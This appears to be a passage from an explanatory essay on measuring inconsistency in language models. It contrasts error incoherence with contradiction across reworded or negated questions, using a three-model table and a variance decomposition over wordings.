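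Splitting error into bias and variance doesn't distinguish these cases, because each could be either random or systematic. An agent that never checks will fail the same way every time, whereas one that checks on half of its runs will produce variance. Someone who wants to repair the agent needs to know the cause, so they would also have to run tests like these.

### A contradiction that repeats every time

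Error incoherence quantifies instability, mostly the random variation in a model's answers to the same question on different runs. It doesn't measure unstable rationality, because Sundaram and Alwar were concerned with what happens when somebody changes the question.

Three imaginary models illustrate the difference. Each rates two sentences, "Vampires exist" and "Vampires do not exist", as true or false. The first always rates both as true. The second answers at random. The third rates each sentence correctly 99% of the time. In the table, each run is a separate conversation.

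| Model | Average error | Chance of contradictory answers | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 0.50 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Answers at random | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Right 99% of the time | 0.01 | 2% | 0.99 |

Error incoherence ranks the models in the opposite order from the one Sundaram and Alwar would want. The model that contradicts itself every time scores 0 because it never changes its answer to either sentence. Its mistake about the first sentence is systematic, and the calculation doesn't compare its answers to the two sentences.

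Researchers could adapt the method by treating the wording as another source of variation. They would mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), so that a sentence and its negation have the same target, and then split the variance again. If $f$ is the mark and $w$ is the wording,

$$\text{variance} = \mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid w)] + \mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[f \mid w]).$$

The first part is the average variation between runs of the same wording. The second is the variation between the average marks for different wordings, which is closer to what Sundaram and Alwar had in mind. For the model that always answers "true", the first part is 0 and the second is 0.25, the largest possible value. For the model that answers at random, the first part is 0.25 and the second is 0. Jev, which was right every time on one version of the Linda problem and wrong every time on another, would also have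 all its variance in the second part.

Hägele and colleagues' runs on GPQA could support a rough version of this analysis, because each model saw every question after ten different sets of examples. Each model gave only three answers per set, which is too few to say much about any one question, though the average over many questions would be steadier. The wording of each question stayed the same, so the researchers would need new runs to study negation or translation.

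The variation between wordings is also the same whether a model passes only the original questions or only the altered ones, so researchers would still have to compare its scores on the two sets.
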